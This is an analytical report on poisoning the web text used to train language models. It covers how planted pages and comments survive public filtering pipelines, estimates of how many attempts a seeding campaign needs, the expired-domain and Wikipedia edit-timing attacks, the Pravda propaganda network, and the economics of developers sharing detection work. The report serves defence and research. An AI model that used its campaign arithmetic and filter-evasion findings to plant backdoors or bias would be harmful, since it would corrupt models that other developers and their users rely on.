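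FineWeb's filters seem to have removed Poison Fountain text because it resembles software documentation, rather than because they detected something wrong with it. Most of the text is written in that style, and FineWeb removed nearly all of the genuine technical documentation too. One Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97 percent of the Poison Fountain text removed, and it removed real documentation at an even higher rate. C4's pipeline has no Gopher rules and kept about half of each.

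DCLM's 0.1 percent retention rate is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because the same pipeline kept only 0.2 percent of ordinary pages and 1.2 percent of text that had already passed FineWeb's filters.

If the filters caught errors, a smaller share of the texts they kept should contain them. Of the 158 texts the team checked, 69.6 percent contained errors. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those, or 85 percent, contained errors. With so few documents, the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that filtering lowered the error rate.

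These filters measure properties of the text, such as its length, repetition or resemblance to approved examples. They don't check its claims against any outside source. To reject the baseball report because it is false, a filter would need a way to check which teams exist.

The classifiers have the same weakness. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than real FineWeb text, 1.21 against 1.14, perhaps because documentation looks educational. On its own, DCLM's classifier would have kept 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain text but only 11.2 percent of ordinary English pages. It would also have kept 89.7 percent of Iocaine's output, which contains no article text. Earlier steps in the DCLM pipeline, which mostly check language and form, had removed nearly all of this material before it reached the classifier.

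The homemade tarpit and Nepenthes both produced nonsense, but their archived pages fared very differently under filtering. Of the homemade tarpit's pages, 69.1 percent survived FineWeb and 63.6 percent survived C4, while only 3.0 percent of Nepenthes's pages survived FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the format of the pages. The homemade tarpit's rates are rough because it supplied only 55 distinct documents, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

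The team also tested text from three published poisoning attacks that had changed a model's behavior in earlier research. The poisoned versions survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same documents.

To test whether a language model would make a better filter, the team asked six models to find the errors that human reviewers had found in 322 Poison Fountain documents, including code. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human reviewers scored 0.92 among themselves. None of the six was among the strongest models available by late 2026. A better one might do well, but running it over billions of pages would be expensive.

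Searching for known falsehoods didn't work either. Poison Fountain rewrites its text for every request, and each error that the reviewers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents the team collected. A developer who found the Fort Worth Astros in one document could not find the others by searching for that name. The researchers had to rely on Common Crawl's record of the pages' addresses.

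In the study, Poison Fountain code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model for programming, 93.6 percent of the time, almost as often as real code, at 95.0 percent. But StarCoder2's pipeline works on files from software repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the code to a site such as GitHub. The result does not apply directly to text from Common Crawl.

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the surviving text, and they could not test the private pipelines of companies such as OpenAI. Their test pages contained only junk, so the survival rates don't apply to a comment planted beneath a genuine article.

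### How alike are the pipelines?

These results suggest that developers do not share a single common filter. C4 kept half of the Poison Fountain text, FineWeb about an eighth, and DCLM one document in a thousand. The filters also differed on good text. C4 kept 79.6 percent of the finished FineWeb sample, while DCLM rejected almost all of it. Even if pipelines share a basic design, as *FLUX* states, leaving out one group of rules or raising a classifier's cutoff can greatly change how much text they keep.

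The resemblance is much closer within families of datasets. Olmo 3's filters are nearly the same as DCLM's, and everything in GneissWeb has already passed through FineWeb. A page that gets into FineWeb has therefore passed the first round of filtering for several later datasets, but it is still unlikely to get into DCLM and its relatives.

None of the three pipelines reliably separates false text from true text of the same kind. C4 kept 50.8 percent of Poison Fountain text and 55.3 percent of real documentation, and DCLM kept almost none of either. FineWeb kept slightly less of the real documentation (0.3 percent) than of Poison Fountain's imitations (1.6 percent). A developer who switches from C4's filters to DCLM's will get much less planted text but also much less of everything else, and there is no reason to expect that a smaller share of the remaining text will be false.

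## How far can one seeding campaign reach through Common Crawl?

The answer depends mainly on the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text someone tries to place on a web page ends up in a finished corpus. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated it for comments planted on other people's pages, such as the Citroën remark under the car review. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three rates:

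P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

Each rate covers only the pages that got through the previous stage.

### The odds for a single comment

Researchers found signs of comment software on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. They replaced the real comments in saved copies of pages with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real sites because that could have harmed the sites and their readers. The extraction tool that the Allen Institute used for its Dolma 3 corpus kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments.

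Dolma 3's filters then removed most of the pages. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8 percent. Checks for English let through 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what remained. That leaves 5.5 percent, and removing duplicates made no difference. The full calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent without explaining the gap, but both figures mean roughly one success in every 700 attempts.

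The planted comments seem to have caused few of the losses. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on earlier attempts, but survival did not improve significantly. This fits the earlier point that most filters evaluate the whole page.

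Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia has of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent of documents. But to reach 0.13 percent, a seeder would have to comment on every page that takes comments. That would be more than 70 million pages in a crawl the size of October 2026's, so 0.13 percent is an upper limit that no campaign is likely to approach.

### From one comment to a campaign

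To get *n* planted pages into a corpus when each has probability *p* of being included, a seeder has to try about *n*/*p* pages. The researchers set *n* at 250 because, in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes, 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With *p* at 0.0013, the seeder has to try about 190,000 pages.

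That number counts attempts on pages drawn at random from the crawl, but 96.6 percent of those pages have no comment section. The seeder would have to post about 6,300 comments, or 250 / (0.719 × 0.055).

In practice the seeder would probably have to try more pages. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23 percent, accepted posts from people without an account. If a seeder could use only such pages, and they were as likely as the rest to reach the corpus, getting 250 in would take attempts on more than 800,000 pages. The simulation also assumed every comment would stay up, but real sites have moderators and spam filters, and the researchers acknowledge they couldn't see protections running on the sites' servers. Their sample contained only pages that CCBot had already collected, and a new comment on one of those can enter the archive only if the crawler comes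 back.

250 comments also probably wouldn't do what Anthropic's 250 documents did. Each of those documents contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, many times the length of an average planted comment. A seeder who wants models to prefer Citroëns also has a different aim, and nobody has found a fixed number of documents that achieves it. The smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested for this purpose was 0.001 percent of the training text, which for their largest model is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments in the finished corpus.

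At the highest dose, 0.1 percent, pretrained models favored the promoted company in 71 to 74 percent of comparisons, compared with 52 to 55 percent for clean models. After further training on ordinary chat and safety examples, the gain fell from about 19 percentage points to 7.4 in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

The 0.13 percent figure also comes from a single pipeline. Survival rates differed so widely between pipelines in Zhang and colleagues' tests that other developers' figures could be far higher or lower. Common Crawl was only a stand-in for large AI companies' private crawlers, which may visit different pages at different times and apply filters that outsiders have never seen.

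Some developers also have a language model rewrite the text that survives filtering, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron-CC. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase several hundred poisoned documents that had passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Random characters following a trigger survived in only 1.2 percent, and the trigger phrase for an attack meant to draw out unsafe answers survived in 6.7 percent. So rewriting would ruin most attacks that depend on exact strings, but a plain claim about cars would usually survive in different words.

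### Why advertisements fail

Ads placed through an ad network don't appear to reach Common Crawl, although buying them might be simpler than posting comments because one purchase can cover thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages and found no text ads. Empty placeholders made up 92.9 percent of the slots. The ad network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and CCBot doesn't run them.

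Some other crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages with scripts running. Most ad slots then filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed the ad in a separate frame, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6 percent added text to the page, but the researchers found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code in it. The study covered ads that networks place automatically and left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner chooses to publish.

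### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Before HalfLife, research on planting material in training data focused on a few known sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two such attacks, one on image collections and one on Wikipedia.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it lapse, somebody else can buy it and supply a different image at the same address. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the images in either of two widely used datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

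To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned only error messages. They could have poisoned more than 800 of the downloads they recorded. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the attack and found none.

Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because it distributes stored copies of pages. Someone who buys a domain today may change what CCBot collects from it next month, but not the copies already stored.

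The attack on Wikipedia relies on timing. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes complete copies of the site that developers use for training. For the English edition, the software made a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A false edit made shortly before that moment can enter the permanent copy even if an editor removes it an hour later.

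The team estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves and based the estimate on records of how long past vandalism lasted. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. The team assumed one attempt per article and ignored account bans and limits on how quickly one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably have reached fewer articles.

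A predictable crawl schedule would help a seeder because once CCBot has collected a planted comment, it stays in the archive even if a moderator deletes it from the site. A seeder who knew when CCBot would visit would need the comment to last only minutes, rather than until the crawler happened to arrive. Common Crawl's monthly schedule is public, but each crawl takes about two weeks, and the order of visits depends on scores and scheduling software. Outsiders probably can't predict its visit to a particular page nearly as well as they could predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied.

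Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50 to 90 percent. They were less hopeful about Common Crawl because nobody edits the web as a whole, no trusted clean copy exists for comparison, and a page may change completely between crawls for legitimate reasons.

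### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that repost material in bulk from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to a company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2025. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, an organization that tracks the network, had collected 15.0 million of its articles from 88 websites in 47 languages by late October 2026. The network was still adding about 18,000 articles a day.

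Some researchers believe the network's main purpose is to influence AI models rather than human readers. Its pages are certainly in Common Crawl, but it is much less clear how many reach finished corpora. No published test shows that they have changed a model through training.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to prioritize the site. Even so, the archive seems to have captured only a small part of the site, since Nelly P. counts 2.4 million articles there by October 2026.

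A count of archived pages can also exaggerate how much text is there. DFRLab spot-checked archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media content, and found no article text. The sites load their articles with scripts, so CCBot had saved the pages without the articles.

Developers can also remove the pages after downloading them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that its developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. They believe they were the first to filter state propaganda this way. If they are right, most other developers rely on general-purpose filters to catch these pages.

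In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi tried to count the network's pages in a finished corpus, NVIDIA's Nemotron, and found 21,998 matching documents in the high-quality part and 6,920 in the low-quality part. But there are good reasons to doubt that most of these came from the network. The same search found matching pages in Common Crawl from as early as 2013, ten years before CheckFirst's collection begins, and about two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia use the name *Pravda* ("truth"), so the search may well have picked up their articles.

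Brandizzi left out English for lack of computing power. He classed only 2.68 percent of the Common Crawl matches as hardcore propaganda. Matches were 15 times as common in Nemotron's high-quality part as in its low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that the filters were missing subtle propaganda, but the same pattern would appear if the matches were ordinary newspaper articles.

DFRLab looked for effects on a model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and checking whether it continued them word for word. It could not test the Pravda pages, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, but it could test older propaganda. The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced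 nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

Neither result establishes how the text reached the model. Meta has its own crawler, and other sites may have copied the RT article, so the model could have learned it without Common Crawl. A model's failure to recite an article also doesn't prove that it never saw the article, since a model can learn a claim without memorizing the page.

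The best-known figures about the network concern material that chatbots retrieve from the web while answering, not training data. Despite its headline, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports such a figure from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33 percent of responses.

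GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports even higher figures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 and 71 percent of their answers on contested topics. GDI also attributes this to live searches on subjects that mainstream outlets barely cover. A developer can deal with this by blocking the sites from search results, without retraining the model.

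### What a common source adds

Without Common Crawl, a seeder could still reach several developers, but each company's crawler would have to find the page while the planted text was still there. Common Crawl only has to capture the page once. Every developer who downloads that snapshot gets the same copy, including developers who start years later, and others can get it from the corpora those developers build.

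This can greatly reduce the cost of a campaign. Suppose a seeder wants *n* planted pages in each of *k* corpora, whose inclusion probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ. If each corpus needed its own campaign, the seeder would have to try

n/p₁ + n/p₂ + … + n/pₖ

pages. If all the corpora come from the same crawl, one campaign can serve for all of them, as long as it is large enough for the corpus with the lowest inclusion probability. The total falls to the largest single term in the sum. For five corpora with Dolma 3's inclusion probability and a target of 250 pages each, that means about 190,000 attempts instead of 950,000, and a sixth such corpus would add nothing to the cost. The saving is proportionally smaller if one corpus is much stricter than the others, because its term then makes up most of the sum. Real crawlers also overlap, so entirely separate campaigns are an extreme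 case.

The calculation gives the average number of planted pages in each corpus, but not whether the same pages end up in every corpus. Nobody seems to have measured how often one planted page survives several developers' pipelines. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they ran the same junk text through three pipelines, but they published a separate survival rate for each. FineWeb kept 13 percent of the Poison Fountain text, for example, so the share that survived both FineWeb and C4 could be anything from zero to 13 percent.

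Ordinary pages offer a rough guide to how seeded pages would fare. *Beyond a Single Extractor* compared three text extraction tools while keeping everything else the same. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61 percent survived with only one. In about a quarter of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, 60 percent or more of those pages came from a single tool. A campaign that relied on a few sites could therefore have many pages in one corpus and almost none in another.

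The corpora that Alrashed and Orabona pooled also differed in their filters and crawl dates. By their token counts, 14 percent of the distinct Arabic text, 18 percent of the Turkish and 20 percent of the Hindi appeared in three or more corpora. The shares in four or more were 5, 9 and 9 percent, respectively. If planted pages follow the same pattern, each will probably reach only a few of the corpora made from Common Crawl.

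That "if" matters most for comments, because two corpora can keep the same page while only one keeps the comment. Researchers could test this by running the HalfLife pages through each public pipeline and recording which pages keep the planted text. Companies would have to run the test on their private pipelines themselves.

The result would also help defenders. If the same planted pages survive in every corpus, a developer who finds them in one can give other developers a list of addresses to remove. That list will miss most of the planted pages in the other corpora if each corpus contains different ones.

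## Why might developers leave detection to others?

A developer that searches Common Crawl for a seeding campaign does all the work of the search. If it then publishes a list of the planted pages, every other developer can remove them with very little effort. Each developer would therefore do best if another did the searching, but if they all wait, nobody searches. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, and use the term free-riding for benefiting from it without contributing.

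The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the severity of this problem in computer security depends on how different people's efforts combine.

### Three ways that efforts combine

In Varian's model, each participant *i* chooses an amount of effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system stays safe. The participant's expected payoff is

vᵢ × P(F) − cᵢ × xᵢ,

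where F is the combined effort of all participants and P(F) is the probability that the system stays safe. More effort always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before.

Varian uses city walls to explain the three versions of F. In the total-effort case, F is the sum of the efforts, as when every builder thickens the same wall. In the weakest-link case, F is the smallest effort, because the enemy climbs over the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so F is the largest effort.

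Searching Common Crawl for campaigns is mostly a total-effort problem, as long as developers share what they find. One developer might check Arabic pages while another looks for suspicious patterns of links, and their discoveries add up. If they would all run much the same search, the problem is closer to best shot, because the second-best search finds nothing new.

Varian finds that the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, while the others free-ride. That participant also stops too early because it ignores the benefit to the others. It may not be the right one for the job, since a company with a lot to lose may search at great expense while a group that could do it cheaply has no reason to start.

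Cleaning one's own corpus fits none of the three cases. When a developer removes planted pages from its own copy, only its own models benefit, so it has a full incentive to do as much as is worthwhile. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang extended Varian's model to include such private measures, which they call self-insurance, in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008). Their standard example is a backup, which limits its owner's losses whatever anyone else does.

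Private measures can crowd out shared ones. In the total-effort version that Grossklags and colleagues use, protection depends on the average effort, so in a group of ten, one member's effort counts for only a tenth. Suppose a member expects to lose 5, and full effort on either kind of measure costs 1. Its effort on shared protection reduces its expected loss by 0.5, while self-insurance removes all 5, so it buys only self-insurance. Averaging probably overstates the problem for Common Crawl, because one company's search covers the same number of pages however many companies use the archive. Varian's version, which adds efforts together instead of averaging them, fits better.

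The weakest-link case most closely fits models trained on other models' output, such as the synthetic text in Nemotron-CC. If a seeder had changed the model that wrote that text, the change could spread even to the models of developers who had carefully cleaned their own crawled text.

In a pure weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant. Identical participants have no free-rider problem, because the level of effort that is best for each is also best for the group. They can still get stuck at a lower level if each expects little from the others. The weakest-link case only partly describes developers, since they can choose which models write their training text and can test the results. They have less control over the chatbot text that ordinary people post on the web.

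### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose ten identical developers use the same archive. Each developer values detection at 5, each unit of effort costs 1, and a total effort of F detects a campaign with probability 1 − e^(−F). The first unit of effort then detects about 63 percent of campaigns, and each further unit detects about 63 percent of those still hidden.

A developer acting alone keeps searching as long as a little more effort brings it more than it costs. The benefit per extra unit is 5e^(−F), so it stops when

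5e^(−F) = 1, or F = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

At that point the probability of detection is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. If the other developers already supply 1.61 units between them, the developer adds none of its own.

If the ten decided together, they would count the benefit to all of them, which is worth 50:

50e^(−F) = 1, or F = ln 50 ≈ 3.91.

Detection would then reach 98 percent, so the developers would miss 2 percent of campaigns instead of the 20 percent they miss when acting alone. The extra 2.3 units of effort would bring the group 9 units of benefit.

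The factor of ten comes from the number of developers. With *n* developers who each value detection at *v*, the share of missed campaigns is 1/v when they act alone and 1/(nv) at the joint optimum. The exact ratio depends on the formula chosen for detection, but Varian shows more generally that when more identical participants join, the best level of effort rises while the actual level stays the same.

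Agreeing to split the larger search equally would not solve the problem, because each developer would be tempted to cheat. A developer that secretly stopped contributing would save its 0.39 share of the cost, while detection would fall only from 98 to 97 percent, a loss to that developer of about 0.05.

The gap changes a good deal when the developers value detection differently.

| Developers | Detection when each acts alone | Detection at the joint optimum |
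|---|---|---|
| Ten that value it at 5 | 80% | 98% |
| One that values it at 15, nine at 5 | 93% | 98% |
| Ten that value it at 0.5 | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, detection is worth less to any single developer than it costs, so nobody searches, even though the ten together would gain from a substantial search.

Varian also considers an attacker who responds to the defense. In that version, safety depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to work as hard as it can. A developer in the example has a ratio of 1/5, and the ten together have a ratio of 1/50. A seeder with a ratio of 1/10 would persist against one developer and give up against the group. However, a seeder that can reach ten models with one campaign may also value success ten times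 as much. Its ratio would then be 1/100, and it would persist against the group too.

### Would real developers behave this way?

A large developer might pay for a thorough search even if nobody helped. In the second row of the table, the developer that values detection at 15 does all the searching and the other nine benefit for free. Together they still miss four times as many campaigns as they would at the joint optimum, compared with ten times as many in the first row. AI development is closer to the second row because a few companies are far bigger than the rest.

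However, the large developer could gain by moving first and committing to do no searching. The others would then search until detection reached 80 percent, which is worth 12 to the large developer, compared with the 11.3 it would have after costs if it did the whole search itself. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, sequential decisions never produce more security than simultaneous ones and can produce less. The commitment works only if the others believe it, and a company with so much at stake may struggle to convince them.

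The model also assumes that whoever finds a campaign tells everybody. A company with better filters can train better models, so it may prefer to keep its methods and findings secret. If all ten developers in the example searched separately and shared nothing, they would spend 16.1 units in total and each would still detect only 80 percent. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from free-riding, because in both cases nobody publishes anything.

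Developers such as Meituan and Reflection have published a good deal about their filters, but that work covers how to keep useful text, and none of it would help a rival find a seeding campaign. A company also has a defensible reason to keep quiet about detection, since seeders can read what it publishes.

A developer might even welcome a rival's contaminated model. Suppose that in the example, the developer loses 0.5 in advantage for each rival that removes a campaign. With nine rivals, a shared discovery is worth 5 − 4.5, or 0.5, which is less than the cost of a unit of effort. The developer would still search for its own benefit but would have no reason to contribute to a shared search.

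Grossklags and colleagues describe a related situation, the weakest-target game, in which an attacker harms only the least protected participants, so each participant mainly wants to avoid being among them. The game fits an attacker choosing which company to break into better than it fits seeding, because text planted in Common Crawl can reach many developers at once. An attack on one developer can also hurt its rivals. Customers who read about one manipulated chatbot may trust all chatbots less, and the manipulated chatbot's output may end up in other developers' training text.

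Developers may spend little on detection simply because they don't think the threat is serious. There is still little evidence that real campaigns change models through training. If detection is worth very little even to all the developers together, doing nothing is the right decision and nobody is free-riding. Their behavior would look the same if detection were worth little to each developer but a lot to all of them together, which is the case in the last row of the table.

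Developers' use of public filters does resemble free-riding, since many of them rely on the school blocklist and on rules that nobody maintains. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* quotes Baack as saying that the care Common Crawl data requires is "often lacking among AI builders." He was mainly concerned with biased and harmful content, which a developer could neglect for either reason.

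### The companies that removed phishing sites

Nobody seems to have measured free-riding among AI developers. The best evidence comes from the fight against phishing, the practice of copying a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Banks hire take-down companies to get these sites removed. Each company compiles a list of known phishing sites, called a feed, from its own detectors and outside sources. In 2008 the companies sold their feeds but did not share them with one another.

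The security researchers Moore and Clayton measured the effect in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). They combined the feeds of two take-down companies with lists from a company whose brand phishers were imitating and from two volunteer projects. This let them see which sites each take-down company had missed, which neither company could see from its own feed. For example, a site imitating a client of company A might appear in company B's feed while company A, the only one with a contract to remove it, didn't know about it. The researchers tracked when the sites disappeared.

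Clayton summarized the main results in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company didn't know about them, and about two days longer when it learned of them after someone else did. He and Moore estimated that the failure to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The estimate covered only two companies' feeds, and several more companies were in the business.

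According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, each of the two companies had about 50 to 100 banks as clients, and more than a third of all pages imitating banks were unknown to the company responsible for removing them.

*Co-operating to Tackle "Phishing"*, a set of slides from a talk by Clayton (2008), shows how uneven the delays were by comparing phishing sites that the imitated brand's owner knew about with those it didn't.

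| Where the phishing site was hosted | Average hours online, owner aware | Average hours online, owner unaware | Median hours online, owner unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 | 114.7 | 29 |
| Hacked computers | 3.5 | 103.8 | 10 |

The medians are far below the averages, so a minority of very long-lived sites must account for much of the delay. Half of the unnoticed sites on hacked computers disappeared within ten hours anyway. Clayton and Moore's best guess was that people had reported these sites directly to internet providers.

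Most of the money at risk belonged to one company's clients. Clayton estimated that, over six months, sharing would have reduced the exposure of company A's banks from $276 million to $113 million, but that of company B's banks only from $32 million to $28.5 million. Company B's lower exposure may be due to its smaller clients rather than better work, because the share of sites that a company missed rose with the size of the client.

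Clayton called the model behind the money figures "rough and ready," and the figures estimate money at risk rather than money stolen. The comparison of lifetimes also has a weakness, because a site that company A failed to notice may have been hard to find in general. Such a site might have lasted longer than average even with sharing, and perhaps attracted fewer victims. But no model is needed to show that some of the unknown sites were already in a competitor's feed, and that a phone call could have led to their removal.

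### Why the companies refused

In *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* on Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore reports that the take-down companies agreed sharing would speed up removals but wanted compensation. Eric Olson, a vice president at Cyveillance, one of these companies, argued that forced sharing would make things worse. He wrote that the best companies had spent heavily on detection and would quit the business if they had to give the results to weaker competitors, so banks would have only the worst companies to choose from.

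Moore accepted that free-riding was a concern but thought Olson exaggerated it. He estimated that phishing sites lasted roughly twice as long because competitors kept their feeds private.

He proposed a members' club. Each company would send its feed to a trusted third party, which would record who reported each site and when, then pass everything on to all the members at once. An auditor would later work out who had benefited. Suppose 500 sites imitate company A's client, and A finds 400 of them while company B finds the other 100. Another 500 imitate B's client, and B finds 300 of them while A finds the other 200. B has received 100 more useful reports than it has given, so it pays A an agreed finder's fee for each of the extra 100.

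A fee like this addresses the flaw in Varian's total-effort case, where a participant ignores the benefit to others. Varian's own solution is to fine the participant that can prevent failure most cheaply. If that participant has to pay for everyone else's losses when the system fails, it will choose the level of effort that is best for the group. For the weakest-link case he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and charges only those who fall short of it.

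Finder's fees create new ways to cheat. A company could copy a site from the shared feed and claim to have found it independently, so Moore suggested adding a few fake addresses to catch anyone who did this. A reader of the blog pointed out that a company might also set up phishing sites to "find" them and collect the fee. An employee of PhishLabs, another company in the industry, thought no company would risk its business that way, but said that take-down companies often got their data from internet providers under contracts that prohibited sharing.

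Antivirus companies faced a similar choice and made the opposite decision. Although they also compete, they have shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s, as Virus Bulletin's *Researchers urge anti-phishing companies to share data* (2008) notes.

One likely reason is that any computer can catch any virus, so every antivirus company needs every sample. But a phishing site imitates one bank and is urgent only for the company the bank has hired. That company's competitors gain nothing directly from reporting the site, and may even gain from a rival's failure.

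Another of the blog's readers suggested that the take-down companies were in an assurance game, in which each player prefers to share if the others do and to hold back if they don't, so both outcomes are stable. Antivirus companies have shared for decades, which fits this idea better than Varian's model, where each participant wants to stop contributing. If AI developers are in an assurance game, the hard part is getting them to start sharing, and they might need little pressure to continue. Moore and Clayton left a formal analysis of the incentives for later work, so it is unclear from the phishing data which model is right.

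### What carries over to web archives

Developers who build on Common Crawl resemble antivirus companies in the most important respect, because a planted page in the archive can reach any of them and one developer's discovery is therefore directly useful to the rest. They also resemble the take-down companies, because their pipelines keep different pages, so each developer may see only part of a campaign.

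Planted pages can take much longer to do harm than phishing sites. A phishing site does much of its damage in hours, so Moore rejected a suggestion that companies share their feeds after a delay. A planted page in an archive does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, which may be months or years later. Developers could therefore wait a few weeks before sharing their findings, keep a brief advantage over their rivals, and still help anyone who had not started training. Removing the page from the corpus does not help a model that has already trained on it.

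Removal also differs in whom it protects. A take-down company that gets a phishing site shut down protects everyone who might have visited it, but a developer that deletes a planted page protects only itself. Every other developer has to delete its own copy, though a shared list of addresses makes that easy.

Phishing sites are also much easier to recognize. A copy of a bank's login page at the wrong address is almost certainly fraudulent, while a comment praising Citroëns may be sincere. Developers would have to spend more to check one another's reports, and a finder's fee would be riskier, because a dishonest company could post such comments itself and then report them.

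Nobody has measured what seeding costs developers or their users, so there is no equivalent of the $326 million estimate. Moore and Clayton hoped that the banks would force the take-down companies to share, since the banks were paying those companies and had the most to gain. A bank could see that a phishing site was still online, but a company that buys access to a chatbot cannot inspect the training text, so it is in a poor position to demand that developers share. Developers may also worry that antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on.

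### Who pays for Common Crawl?

Varian's model allows for a participant that could search easily but has little reason to. Common Crawl may be one. It handles every page before any developer does, but it doesn't sell models, so it loses little if a model absorbs propaganda. Its budget is also tiny compared with those of the companies that use it.

Common Crawl's expenses rose from $170,140 in 2022 to $600,149 in 2023 and $1,326,638 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a summary of the organization's tax filings. In 2024 it paid Skrenta $179,211 and Lindahl, its chief technology officer, $173,283. Hiring two more people at Lindahl's pay to look for seeding would have increased that year's expenses by about a quarter.

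Those accounts may leave out much of the cost of running Common Crawl. Skrenta told The Atlantic that it costs "millions of dollars," according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Storage may account for part of the difference. IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile by an association of web archives, says that the archive is part of Amazon's Open Data Sponsorship Program. Amazon develops AI models, so this is also support from an AI company, although it would not appear as a cash donation.

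For about 15 years, nearly all of Common Crawl's money came from the family foundation of its founder, Elbaz. This looks like the total-effort case, in which the person who cares most pays for everything. The pattern changed in 2023, when Common Crawl reported $1,297,751 in donations on its tax return, *Form 990-PF*.

| Donor | Gift in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 |
| Anthropic | $250,000 |
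| OpenAI | $250,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $100,000 |
| A Stanford University fund | $100,000 |
| DuckDuckGo, a search company | $50,000 |
| Allen Institute for AI | $25,000 |
| Civic Ventures | $12,500 |

The AI industry's share depends on which donors are counted as part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave 39 percent. The figure rises to 48 percent with the Allen Institute and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, and to 52 percent with DuckDuckGo as well.

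The same question applies to the News/Media Alliance's figure of over 60 percent of donations for 2024. A tax return lists donors and amounts but not ties to AI, so the Alliance had to decide which donors had such ties. It counted "at least 8 out of 13 donors." Its letter names only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, and it included the last because of a connection to Google. Those three gave over half of the group's money, or more than 30 percent of all donations.

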